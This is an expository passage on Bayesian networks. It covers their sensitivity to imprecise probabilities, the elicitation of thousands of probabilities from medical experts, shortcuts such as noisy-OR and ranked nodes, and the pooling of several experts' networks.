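The prior probabilities mattered less than the conditional ones. When all the diseases had the same prior, the network still got 53 of the 60 cases right. Diagnoses that depend on a single finding were the most sensitive to errors. In Pathfinder, for example, the diagnosis of hairy cell leukaemia depends on the presence of hairy cells, and an error in the probabilities for that finding was enough to cause a missed diagnosis.

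### Noise in networks for liver disease

The best-known evidence for robustness came from members of the group that had built QMR-DT. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) reported in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* that large amounts of noise in the probabilities caused "only modest reductions in diagnostic performance" in networks for liver and bile disease. In a companion paper, *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment and try to explain the result.

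They extracted three smaller networks from CPCS, a large internal-medicine network. These had two, three and four diseases, and 42, 146 and 245 variables respectively. They generated simulated patients from CPCS and revealed each patient's findings in five phases, from the symptoms a patient volunteers to the results of a biopsy. They then added noise to the log-odds of the link, leak or prior probabilities and measured the average probability each network assigned to the true diagnosis.

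Henrion and colleagues added noise to the base-10 log-odds with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3, so even the mildest setting typically multiplied or divided the odds by ten. A link probability of 0.8 could easily become 0.98 or 0.29. This noise is about nine times the largest normal noise in the Pathfinder follow-up.

Without noise, the networks assigned an average probability of 0.73 to diseases that were present and 0.97 to the absence of diseases that were not. Noise in the links reduced the first average but had no detectable effect on the second. Noise in the leaks did the reverse, except at the highest setting, and noise in the priors slightly reduced both. Noise in the links mattered most because the strength of evidence from a finding is a concave function of its link probability, so random errors weaken the evidence on average and the network misses more diseases.

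Henrion and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect is small. One is that many of the correct probabilities were close to 0 or 1. When all the findings were included, the average probability assigned to the truth was 0.978. Halving the odds lowers a probability of 0.978 only to 0.957, whereas it lowers 0.5 to 0.33.

Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an average. Suppose that 70 percent of the patients with certain findings have a disease. System A always gives these patients a probability of 0.7. System B is noisy and gives them 1 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both systems assign the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Henrion and colleagues, whose paper has 0.56 because of an arithmetic slip, conclude that this kind of noise should not concern us.

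But the difference between the systems would matter to the patients. A doctor who treats when the probability is above one half would treat everyone under system A and a random half under system B. B is also wrong for 30 percent of the patients for whom it reports certainty. The Brier score does distinguish the two systems. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and A scores 0.21 while B scores 0.30. Henrion and colleagues concede that their measure can reward a network for stating the wrong probabilities. They also warn that networks for prediction, or networks without noisy-ORs, may be more sensitive.

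### What the average hides

Most of the replies criticize this measure. In their 2000 paper *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013) object that errors in the numbers appear as variation in the answers from case to case, which an average hides.

Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, make the same complaint and add one about the noise. Log-odds noise is a sensible model of an imprecise expert only while the resulting probabilities cluster around a single peak. At a standard deviation of 1 or more, as in every setting of the 1996 experiment, they cluster near 0 and near 1, which describes an expert who is almost certain but has picked a side at random. This objection makes the experiment's measure of diagnosis look suspect, because a good one should have fallen sharply when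 the numbers became nearly meaningless. It doesn't by itself show that precision matters, since milder noise ought to do less harm. Kipersztok and Wang propose looking at the order of the most probable causes instead, and find that some of their three networks for diagnosing aircraft faults are more sensitive than people had believed.

A third objection is that the 1996 networks may not be typical. In *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues point out that all three had a relatively simple shape, and that later analyses of real networks found very high sensitivities.

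Agnieszka Oniśko and Marek Druzdzel reran the experiment on Hepar II, a network of 70 variables for liver disease, with the records of 699 real patients. They report in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) that the average probability of the true disease rose as they added noise. This is probably because symmetric noise in the log-odds tends to raise small priors. The ranking of diseases for individual patients also changed, including which disease came first.

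They then counted correct diagnoses instead, on Hepar II and seven smaller networks they learned from public medical data. Accuracy fell in every network as the noise increased. The loss was negligible when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.2. Noise at that level typically changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.6. This agrees well with the Pathfinder follow-up, whose largest normal noise was about 0.11 on the same scale.

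Oniśko and Druzdzel also imitated overconfident experts, whose probabilities are too extreme, and underconfident ones. Overconfidence did the least harm and underconfidence the most. Part of this difference comes from how they generated the errors. To simulate overconfidence, they moved probability from the smallest entry in a row to the largest, so the change could never exceed the smallest entry. To simulate underconfidence, they took probability from the largest entry, which allowed much larger changes. Unlike Nathwani, their simulated overconfident expert also never turns a small probability into zero. The numbers in all eight networks originally came from patient data, so the study measures the effect of artificial errors, not of the errors that experts make.

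Henrion and colleagues had concluded that getting the findings, diseases and relationships right matters much more than getting precise numbers. The evidence for that is also mixed. Oniśko and Druzdzel, in *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, removed half the arcs from six medical networks and lost only a few percentage points of accuracy. But they relearned the probabilities from data after each removal, which would not be possible with an expert's network. One of the networks was also right 78 percent of the time with no arcs, because its output was always the most common diagnosis.

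### One number at a time

Noise experiments test how well a network performs when all its numbers contain errors. A builder also needs to know which numbers matter most, and can find out through one-way sensitivity analysis, which varies one table entry while holding the others fixed.

The effect of one entry has a simple form. In the naive sum for $\Pr(a, e)$, the probability of answer $a$ together with evidence $e$, every term is a product with one entry from each table. An entry $x$ for a yes/no variable therefore appears once in a term, or $1-x$ appears once, or neither does. Adding up the terms gives a linear function of $x$. The same is true of $\Pr(e)$, and the posterior is the ratio of the two:

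$$\Pr(a \mid e) = \frac{\alpha x + \beta}{\gamma x + \delta}$$

If the variable has more than two values, the analysis rescales the other probabilities in the row in proportion, and the form stays the same.

In the engineer's bearing network, let $x$ be the prior probability of a worn bearing, which the engineer put at 0.1. A worn bearing leads to a shutdown with probability 0.7466 and a sound one with probability 0.1642. These two figures do not depend on $x$, so

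$$\Pr(F \mid S) = \frac{0.7466\,x}{0.7466\,x + 0.1642\,(1-x)} = \frac{0.7466\,x}{0.5824\,x + 0.1642}$$

At $x = 0.1$ this gives the familiar 0.336. For the second engineer, who puts the chance of wear at 0.3, it gives 0.66. The slope of the function at the expert's own value, ignoring its sign, is the sensitivity value. Here it is

$$\frac{0.7466 \times 0.1642}{(0.5824 \times 0.1 + 0.1642)^2} \approx 2.48$$

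so an error of 0.01 in the prior shifts the answer by about 0.025.

Computing these functions used to be slow. A program that tries eleven values for each of the 571 numbers in ALARM has to run inference 6,281 times. Kjærulff and van der Gaag showed that, for one probability of interest, a clique tree gives the functions for every entry in the network after one inward sweep of messages and two outward ones. With this method, sensitivity analysis takes little more computation than an ordinary query, but it is infeasible wherever exact inference is. Software for it is now easy to find. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) uses an R package called bnmonitor and cites an exact method called YODO.

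### Why changes near 0 and 1 matter most

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a paper from 2002, explain much of the disagreement with a theorem. If $p$ is an entry for a yes/no variable and $q$ is the posterior, then in any network whatever

$$\left|\frac{dq}{dp}\right| \le \frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}$$

The right-hand side is large when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and small when $q$ is close to 0 or 1. An answer is therefore most fragile when the table entry is extreme and the answer itself is middling. The 1996 networks looked robust because they mostly gave extreme answers.

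Integrating the inequality shows that, for a change of any size, the log-odds of the answer can't move further than the log-odds of the entry. The alarm example from the discussion of sampling comes very close to this limit. With a false-alarm rate of 0.0001, the probability of a fault after an alarm was 0.91. If the true rate is 0.001, that probability drops to 0.50. The expert's estimate of the rate was off by less than 0.001 in absolute terms, but by a factor of ten in relative terms. The same absolute error in the 0.99 probability of an alarm given a fault would make no visible difference to the answer.

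Chan and Darwiche found similar cases in a small network about a fire alarm. Given a report that people are leaving the building and no sign of smoke, the network gives a probability of 0.50 that someone has tampered with the alarm. Lowering the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047 raises that probability to 0.65.

The rule needs no inference, so a builder can apply it to a network that is too large for inference. But it gives only an upper bound on the effect of an error, and the bound may be far above the actual effect. For example, the engineer's probability of a shutdown with neither vibration nor heat is 0.01. The theorem allows a slope of up to 22.5 for this entry, but the true slope is 0.96. The rule also covers only one entry at a time. If twenty entries are wrong, their effects on the log-odds can add up, although errors in different directions will partly cancel.

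### Which numbers deserve more of the expert's time

The engineer replaces the bearing if the probability of wear is above 0.2. After a shutdown the probability is 0.336, so it is useful to know how wrong each of the expert's numbers could be before the decision changed.

| Probability of | Engineer's value | Sensitivity value | Values for which replacing is still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| a worn bearing | 0.1 | 2.48 | above 0.052 |
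| shutdown with neither vibration nor heat | 0.01 | 0.96 | below 0.25 |
| vibration with a sound bearing | 0.1 | 0.76 | below 0.40 |
| heat with a sound bearing | 0.2 | 0.65 | below 0.55 |
| shutdown with heat only | 0.5 | 0.20 | any |
| vibration with a worn bearing | 0.8 | 0.15 | above 0.03 |
| shutdown with both | 0.95 | 0.14 | above 0.22 |
| heat with a worn bearing | 0.7 | 0.11 | any |
| shutdown with vibration only | 0.6 | 0.04 | any |

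Three of the nine numbers could take any value without bringing the answer below the threshold. The prior deserves the most attention because halving it brings the answer just below the threshold.

How unsure the expert is also matters. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, suggest starting with quick, rough answers and asking the expert for a plausible interval around each. Suppose the engineer is confident only that the prior probability of wear lies between 0.04 and 0.2. The probability of wear after a shutdown could then be from 0.16 to 0.53. If instead the chance of a shutdown with neither symptom lies between 0.001 and 0.05, that probability stays between 0.30 and 0.34. Looking up how often bearings wear out would therefore help the engineer more than refining the chance of a shutdown with neither symptom.

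Coupé and colleagues propose that the builder refine the numbers that have the largest effects when varied over their intervals, if a better source exists and is worth consulting. The builder then repeats the analysis, because the sensitivities change as the numbers do. When they proposed the procedure, they had little practical experience with it beyond a preliminary trial on a network for congenital heart disease.

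The analysis also has to cover many kinds of case, because the evidence entered changes which probabilities can affect the answer. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, a 2001 paper (van der Gaag and Renooij, 2013), studied a network for staging oesophageal cancer, with 42 variables and 932 probabilities. Without evidence, only 206 of the probabilities could affect the answer. When the data of 156 real patients were entered, one patient at a time, as many as 826 could.

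For one patient, lowering a single false-positive rate from 0.05 to 0.048 changed the most likely stage, and so perhaps the treatment. But the two leading stages were already almost equally likely, at most about half a percentage point apart judging by the slopes that van der Gaag and Renooij report. For another patient, a similar probability could take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the most likely stage.

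One-way analysis can miss errors that matter only in combination. If the engineer's prior should have been 0.06, the probability of wear after a shutdown is 0.22. If instead sound bearings vibrate with probability 0.2, not 0.1, the probability of wear is 0.27. Replacing the bearing is still right in both cases. But if both numbers are wrong, the probability is 0.18, and the engineer should leave the bearing alone. A program can analyse pairs of numbers in a similar way, but there are soon too many pairs to examine. For larger combinations, van der Gaag and colleagues return to adding random noise to all the numbers at once, and look at the whole spread of answers instead of the average.

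## Getting thousands of probabilities from an expert, 1995 to 2026

Sensitivity analysis can show a builder which probabilities to refine, but it needs a complete set to start from. By the mid-1990s, builders had found that experts could usually supply a graph. Supplying the probabilities was far harder, as *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) explains. The oesophagus network, the cancer-staging network from the previous section, is a well-documented case. A group at Utrecht University built it with two specialists in gastrointestinal cancer from the Netherlands Cancer Institute.

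### The oesophagus network

The institute treated about 80 patients a year for oesophageal cancer and chose their therapy with a standard protocol. One patient in four developed complications from the treatment. The network was meant to improve on the protocol by estimating how far a patient's cancer had spread and the likely effects of each treatment. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes how it was built. In eleven interviews of two to four hours each, the two oncologists named the variables and answered questions such as "What could cause this effect?". The graph had over 70 variables and needed more than 4,000 probabilities.

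The team first looked for these numbers in patient records and published studies. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the team could collect only 185 records, from 1978 to 1985. These were far too few, so they were set aside for testing the network. The published studies contained plenty of probabilities, but the network could use hardly any of them. Many studies gave the probability of a symptom in patients with a condition but not in patients without it. Others gave probabilities in the wrong direction. A study might report that 70 percent of patients with oesophageal cancer smoke, when the network needed the probability that a smoker develops the cancer. No study had probabilities for stages of the disease that doctors cannot observe. Many studies also described a different population of patients or did not specify theirs.

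That left the oncologists' own judgement. The team spent over a year, on and off, trying standard ways of obtaining it:

- **A plain scale.** The oncologists marked their answers on a line labelled 0, 50 and 100. They complained that it gave them "very little to go by". They also had to put all the probabilities of one distribution on the same line, and tended to space the marks evenly.
- **Mathematical notation.** The team wrote each question as a conditional probability, and the oncologists kept confusing the two sides of the bar.
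- **Frequencies.** The team asked them to imagine 100 patients with, for example, a long tumour of a certain shape, and to say how many could swallow only liquids. Psychologists recommend this format because it reduces some common errors, but the oncologists had seen too few such patients to picture a hundred.
- **Gambles.** In one lottery, the expert wins a two-week holiday if a patient's tumour is longer than 10 cm, and a chocolate bar otherwise. In the other, the interviewer sets the chance of the holiday and adjusts it until the expert has no preference. The oncologists found these bets hard to imagine and sometimes unethical.

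The gambles were also slow. At five minutes each, 4,000 would take more than 330 hours. The wheel of fortune is slow too, and Renooij adds that people can hardly tell a very small slice from an even smaller one.

### Words and numbers on one scale

The team then designed a faster method. They wrote each question in everyday language and put beside it a vertical line with numbers on one side and words on the other. One question described a patient with a short tumour of a certain shape and asked how likely the tumour was to have reached a particular layer of the oesophageal wall.

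| Word | certain | probable | expected | fifty-fifty | uncertain | improbable | impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 85 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

The words on the scale came from earlier studies in which the team asked people which expressions they used, how they would rank them and how far apart the expressions seemed. The words are near the numbers but not level with them, because they are not exact equivalents. This was useful in practice, since the oncologists took "improbable" to mean 5 percent or less.

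Each question had its own line, but the team put all the questions whose answers had to sum to 1 on the same sheet or on adjacent ones. The oncologists spread the sheets out on the table, answered the easiest questions first and divided the remaining probability among the others. The team told them that rough answers would do, because a sensitivity analysis would later show which ones were worth refining.

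With this method the oncologists gave 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, not counting time for explanation. The part of the network concerned with staging needed 900 probabilities and took five interviews of about two hours each, or roughly 90 probabilities an hour overall. *Probabilities for a Probabilistic Network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2001), an earlier report on the project, adds that the interviews were spread over fifteen months. For each interview, the interviewers needed about ten hours to prepare the questions and two to five hours to process the answers, so they spent another 60 to 75 hours beyond the ten with the experts.

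The oncologists also devised a shortcut, which the team called a trend. After giving the probabilities of how deeply one type of tumour grows into the wall of the oesophagus, they said that patients with another type were "10% worse off". The team took this to mean that a tenth of the patients at each depth would instead have a tumour one level deeper. If the four depths had probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first type, they would have 0.18, 0.38, 0.31 and 0.13 for the second. Trends supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities. They save much time, but an expert who uses one cannot say that the second type of tumour is worse only at certain depths.

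### How good the numbers were

Witteman and Renooij (2002), in *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale*, tested the scale on 107 students. They asked eight questions whose answers can be calculated, such as the chance that two people in a class of 20 share a birthday. About half the students used the scale with words and numbers, and the rest used one with only numbers. The words made no difference to accuracy. On the birthday question, where the correct answer is 41 percent, the average guess was between 16 and 26 percent in every group. Students who had the words felt more certain of their answers, but certainty was unrelated to accuracy. The scale makes a long interview more bearable, which matters when there are thousands of questions, but an expert's confidence in using it is not evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

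For the oesophagus network, the team could compare 368 of the oncologists' probabilities with frequencies in the patient records. It calculated a 95 percent confidence interval around each frequency, and 250 of the oncologists' probabilities, or 68 percent, fell inside. About 95 percent should have done so if all the probabilities had been correct and the intervals reliable. But the comparison is hard to interpret because many intervals were so wide that almost any answer would fit. One, based on five patients, ran from 0.17 to 1. Others were too narrow, because the formula gives an interval of zero width whenever none or all of the relevant patients had the feature. For example, an expert's probability of 0.02 would count as a mismatch with a frequency of zero among ten patients.

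The team could also check 23 of the trends. The records supported nine of them, but again there were often very few patients to compare.

Some patterns in the answers are worrying regardless of what is in the records. The oncologists gave 412 probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Of these, 144 are in the table that defines the cancer's stage and are correct by definition. The other 268 make up over a third of the probabilities outside that table, and errors near 0 and 1 can do the most damage. The scale may have contributed, since it has no mark between 0 and 15 percent. However, the oncologists said they had never wanted to give more extreme values, and they often wrote in 2, 5 or 10 percent. Excluding 0 and 1, a fifth of the answers they gave directly were exactly one of the printed numbers, which suggests that the labels influenced some answers.

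Renooij describes several other biases that affect any such interview. People judge an event as more probable if examples come to mind easily, they stay too close to the first number they consider, and they neglect how common something is in general. Training can reduce these errors if the expert practises on events with known frequencies, but a hidden stage of a disease has no known frequency. Asking every question twice would at least show whether the expert is consistent, but is impractical with thousands of questions. Renooij suggests showing the expert whole distributions for different conditions side by side, so the expert can check whether the differences look right.

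### The test on patients

The oesophagus network is best known for finding the correct stage for 85 percent of patients. The 2001 report mentions 185 patients, but 29 had no recorded stage, so the percentage refers to the other 156. The team entered each patient's symptoms and test results and compared the most probable stage with the one the patient's doctor had recorded. In the first test, the two agreed for only 51 percent of patients. The team then corrected the records, added three variables to the network and ran the test again.

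| Recorded stage, from least to most advanced | Matches in the first test | Matches in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 35 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 35 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 (51%) | 132 of 156 (85%) |

Most of the improvement was in stage IVA. Many records noted whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes in the abdomen, but not how the doctors knew. The network included only one test for this, a recent surgical procedure that few of these patients can have had, so the team had no way to enter the information. The new variables represented other tests, and the team entered the recorded facts as the results of those tests. This repaired a gap in the graph, but it also gave the network information very close to the stage it was supposed to predict.

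Another reason for caution is that the oncologists decided ten of the recorded stages were wrong, and these were corrected. In the 2001 report, van der Gaag and colleagues describe examining the patients whom the network had staged differently from the records. Correcting only those records would favour the network, because any errors that agreed with it would remain. In the 2002 article, van der Gaag and colleagues state that they checked every patient's data, whether or not the network had been right. Either way, the second test used the same patients who had revealed the faults, so the network would probably score below 85 percent on new patients.

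The network did much better than a program that always answers "stage III", which would be right for 30 percent of these patients, so the graph and the oncologists' rough numbers together contain a good deal of correct knowledge about staging. But the test is weak evidence about the individual probabilities. It counts only the top-ranked stage, so a network that gives the correct stage a probability of 0.4 can score as well as one that gives it 0.99. Accuracy rose from 51 to 85 percent without any refinement of the original numbers, which suggests they were not the main problem in the first test. The test also left out the more than 3,000 probabilities outside the staging part, including those for the effects of treatment, which were the purpose of the project.

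### Asking for fewer numbers

The expert can instead give only a few numbers, from which a rule calculates the rest of the table. One such rule, the noisy-OR, needs one number per cause. In *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (2007), Fenton, Neil and Caballero cite an experiment in which people gave better answers when asked for these numbers than when asked for complete tables. The true probabilities in that experiment followed a noisy-OR, so it shows that the questions are easier to answer but doesn't show that the rule fits real problems.

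A builder can test how the noisy-OR rule affects performance by replacing the tables of a finished network with noisy-ORs and comparing the two versions. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* does this with a hand-built network. Such comparisons have generally found only a small loss of performance, although careless use of the rule can do substantial harm. An expert who accepts the rule can no longer say that two causes reinforce each other or that one of them prevents the effect.

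Interpolation also works for other kinds of influence. The expert fills in a few rows of the table, typically the extreme cases, and says how much each parent matters. A program calculates the rows in between. Suppose the engineer puts the probability of a shutdown at 0.01 with neither vibration nor heat and at 0.95 with both, and says that vibration accounts for 55 percent of the difference. Linear interpolation gives 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.94, or about 0.53, for vibration only and about 0.43 for heat only.

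The engineer's own figures were 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.10. No choice of weights can produce both, because linear interpolation makes the two middle rows add up to the same total as the two extreme rows, 0.96. The rule assumes that vibration raises the probability by the same amount whether or not the machine is hot. The error is harmless here, since it only changes the probability of a worn bearing after a shutdown from 0.336 to 0.35. More elaborate methods interpolate between whole distributions, but they also have to assume some regular pattern between the cases the expert has described.

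### Ranked nodes

Fenton and colleagues developed ranked nodes for variables with ordered values, such as "very low" to "very high". If a variable and its two parents each have five values, the variable's table has 125 entries. Experts who try to fill in such a table by hand contradict themselves, and they often ask for seven values instead of five.

The method places each variable on a hidden scale from 0 to 1. "Very low" covers the first fifth, "low" the second, and so on. For each combination of the parents' values, a formula gives a central value for the child. The program draws a normal (bell-shaped) curve around it, cuts the curve off at 0 and 1, and rescales the rest to an area of 1. The area over each fifth is the probability of the child's corresponding value. With two parents, the expert supplies only a weight for each parent and one number for the width of the curve.

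The simplest formula is a weighted average. In one of the authors' projects, however, the experts said that software testing works only if the staff are good and also put in enough effort, though very good staff can make up for a little missing effort. An average would let either one compensate for the other. For such cases, the authors use a weighted minimum. With parents $x_1$ and $x_2$ and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the central value is

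$$\min\left(\frac{w_1x_1+x_2}{w_1+1},\; \frac{x_1+w_2x_2}{1+w_2}\right)$$

Weights of 1 give the ordinary average, and very large weights give the lower of the two values. The next table compares the two formulas for the effectiveness of testing, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and each parent in the middle of its interval. The weights for staff and effort are 3 and 2 in the average, and 7 and 3 in the minimum.

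| Staff quality | Effort | Formula | Centre | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very low | very low | either | 0.10 | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| very low | very high | average | 0.42 | 1% | 41% | 54% | 4% | 0% |
| very low | very high | minimum | 0.20 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| very high | very low | average | 0.58 | 0% | 4% | 54% | 41% | 1% |
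| very high | very low | minimum | 0.30 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| very high | very high | either | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The experts wanted a result near "very low" when only effort was high, and near "low" when only the staff were good, which the minimum provides with these weights. (Fenton and colleagues use weights of 3 and 1, but in their formula these put the centres at 0.3 and 0.5, higher than the experts had described.)

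Ranked nodes cannot represent a distribution with two peaks, and in this basic form the curve is equally wide in every row, so it cannot show that the expert is more certain about one combination than another. The values must also be ordered to match their effect. Workload breaks this condition, because people concentrate badly when they have either too much or too little to do. The authors solve this by adding a variable with the values "normal" and "abnormal" between workload and concentration. They report that their formulas covered almost all the ranked tables they needed in their own projects. Two of them work for the company behind AgenaRisk, the commercial program that automates the method.

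### Changing the graph to shrink a table

Adding variables can also reduce the number of probabilities an expert must supply. A yes/no variable with ten yes/no parents needs 1,024. If the parents fall into two groups of five, and each group acts through a single new yes/no variable, the expert needs only 68: 32 for each new variable and four for the original one. This can also reduce the computation needed for inference, because a clique tree no longer has to hold all ten parents in the same clique. However, the model loses any distinction within a group that the new variable does not pass on.

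Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, compare five ways of simplifying a graph. They used a network for cardiovascular risk with probabilities from about 205,000 health records, so they knew the table they were trying to approximate. The table gives the probability of anxiety for each of the 24 combinations of sex, depression, high blood pressure and three levels of sleep. For each method, they searched for the version closest to this table. The errors below are their total errors divided by the 24 rows.

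| Change to the graph | Numbers needed | Average error | What the expert can no longer express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one parent | 12 | 0.027 | any effect of that parent |
| Merge two parents with a logical rule | 8 | 0.021 | differences between cases that the rule treats alike |
| Merge all parents with one rule | 2 | 0.053 | more than two different probabilities |
| Give each parent its own mechanism | 9 | 0.023 | causes whose mechanisms affect one another |
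| Give each group of parents its own mechanism | 14 | 0.015 | the same, for causes in different groups |

In the last two methods, each parent or group of parents switches a hidden mechanism on or off with some probability, and a fixed rule determines the effect from which mechanisms are on. The noisy-OR is a special case of the fourth method. The fifth method was the most accurate, but it gave the smallest reduction in how many numbers the expert had to supply. Its best version separated high blood pressure from the other three parents, so the expert still had to fill in a table of 12 numbers for those three.

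These errors are the smallest the computer could find when given the right answers, and an expert would probably do worse. To merge all the parents with one rule, the expert would have to choose among more than eight million ways of dividing the 24 cases into two groups. The best pair to merge was high blood pressure and sleeping for more than nine hours, which few experts would think of. The best parent to remove was depression, which a doctor might well have kept in a model of anxiety. This example gives some reason to doubt Drury and colleagues' expectation that experts will find it fairly easy to say which parents matter least.

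The measure of error also understates the inaccuracy, because it gives little weight to errors in extreme probabilities. Anxiety is rare in many of the rows, so an error of 0.02 could double a probability or reduce it to almost zero. Drury and colleagues chose this measure because experts find extreme probabilities hard to judge.

### Where builders get their numbers

Most published networks in some fields still depend on experts. Drury and colleagues cite a review of environmental risk models in which 18 of the 69 networks with a stated source for their numbers used expert judgement alone and 41 combined it with data. In a review of ecosystem service models, the figures were 13 and 23 out of 44.

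Formal procedures for questioning experts, most of them designed for groups, reduce some biases but take too long to use for thousands of probabilities. British government guidance, which Drury and colleagues quote, recommends using quicker methods first and saving the formal ones for the quantities that matter most. The Utrecht team had planned to do the same.

Builders still have little evidence for choosing between the shortcuts. Drury and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each table, starting with parents that can safely be removed, and say that precise rules for the choice may be impossible. They are now building a network with a full formal procedure and plan to compare it with a second network, built for the same problem using the shortcuts.

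## Combining the networks of several experts, 1999 to 2026

Most of the networks described so far represent one expert's opinion. A builder who consults several experts separately gets several networks, which may differ in their arcs and probabilities, and would like to combine them by keeping whatever the experts agree on and averaging the rest. In the 1999 paper *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) proved that no reasonable rule for combining probabilities can do this in general, even when all the experts draw the same graph.

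### Linear and logarithmic pooling

An opinion pool is a rule that turns several probability distributions into one. The two standard pools work on the full joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination $\omega$ of the variables' values. Each expert $i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The linear pool is a weighted average:

$$\Pr_0(\omega) = \sum_i \alpha_i \Pr_i(\omega)$$

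The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\Pr_0(\omega) \propto \prod_i \Pr_i(\omega)^{\alpha_i}$$

Suppose two equally weighted experts agree that events A and B are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1.

| Combination | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
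| A and B | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

In the linear pool, A and B each have probability 0.5. The probability of both is 0.41, but it would be 0.25 if they were independent, so a network for this distribution needs an arc between A and B that neither expert drew. The dependence makes sense for someone who thinks either expert could be right. If B happens, that person should put more trust in the expert who expected B, and that expert also expected A.

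The logarithmic pool keeps the independence here, and it also gives the same answer whether pooling comes before or after conditioning on new evidence. The order matters for the linear pool. If both experts learn that B has happened, their probabilities for A are still 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5, but pooling first and then conditioning on B gives 0.82. However, the linear pool gives the same probability for a single event whether the builder pools whole distributions or only the experts' probabilities for that event. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that no pool has both of these consistency properties, unless it departs from probabilities that all the experts agree on or always returns the same expert's probabilities.

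### What no pool can preserve

Pennock and Wellman asked whether some other pool could keep every independence between two variables on which the experts agree. They considered four requirements:

- If all the experts have the same distribution, the pool returns it.
- The pool does not always copy one particular expert.
- The ratio between the pooled probabilities of two combinations depends only on the probabilities that the experts give to those two.
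- If all the experts hold that two variables are independent, they are independent in the pool.

No pool meets all four requirements. The proof adapts an earlier argument by Genest and Carl Wagner, which shows that the last two requirements force the pool to be a weighted average plus a constant. The first requirement makes the constant zero, leaving the linear pool, which loses independences unless one expert has all the weight. Dropping the first requirement doesn't give a useful pool, since a pool can meet the other three by ignoring the experts and making every combination equally probable.

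The logarithmic pool does preserve a weaker kind of agreement. If the experts agree that a variable is independent of all the remaining variables once certain others are known, the pooled distribution keeps that independence, so a tree that all the experts accept stays a tree. But two causes of a common effect can become dependent. Suppose two experts agree that A and B are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5. They also agree about an effect C, except when A and B both occur, where one expert gives C a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The geometric means are then 0.3 for C and 0.3 for its absence. These add up to only 0.6, so pooling lowers the probability that A and B both occur. After rescaling, that probability is 0.167, while A and B each have a probability of 0.444. A and B are therefore no longer independent, and neither has the probability of 0.5 on which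 both experts agreed.

### What the combined network costs

To build a network for the logarithmic pool, a program converts each expert's graph into a moral graph, as it would for a clique tree, and combines all their edges in one graph. It then triangulates that graph and gives each edge a direction. Pennock and Wellman's algorithm fills in the tables in time that grows as $n m^2 2^q$, where $n$ is the number of experts, $m$ is the number of variables, and $q$ is the maximum number of parents per variable in the combined network.

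Combining networks can make $q$ much larger than it is in any expert's own network. Suppose 900 binary variables form a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns. One expert draws arcs only along the rows, and the other only down the columns. Each network is a set of separate chains, on which inference is easy. The combined graph has a treewidth of 30, so a clique tree for it needs tables with about two billion entries.

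A network for the linear pool generally needs an arc between every pair of variables, so it is not worth building. A program can instead keep the experts' networks separate, run inference in each and average the results. To find a conditional probability $\Pr(x \mid e)$, it has to average $\Pr(x,e)$ and $\Pr(e)$ separately, then divide the first average by the second. This takes only as much computation as running each expert's network. Ng and Abramson, who had tested how Pathfinder responds to noise, built a prototype for lymph-node diseases that kept the experts' networks separate in this way.

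### Averaging the tables entry by entry

If the experts have drawn the same graph, averaging each entry of their probability tables keeps the graph but can distort the probabilities. Pennock and Wellman give an example with one arc, from A to B.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of B given A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability of B without A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
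| Probability of B that follows | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.525 |

In the last row, the averaged tables give B a lower probability than either expert does. If both experts had drawn the arc from B to A to express the same opinions, averaging their tables would have given B a probability of 0.63. Pennock and Wellman proved that any rule that works table by table, not only averaging, must sometimes give results that depend on the direction of the arcs, unless it overrides unanimous experts or always copies one of them.

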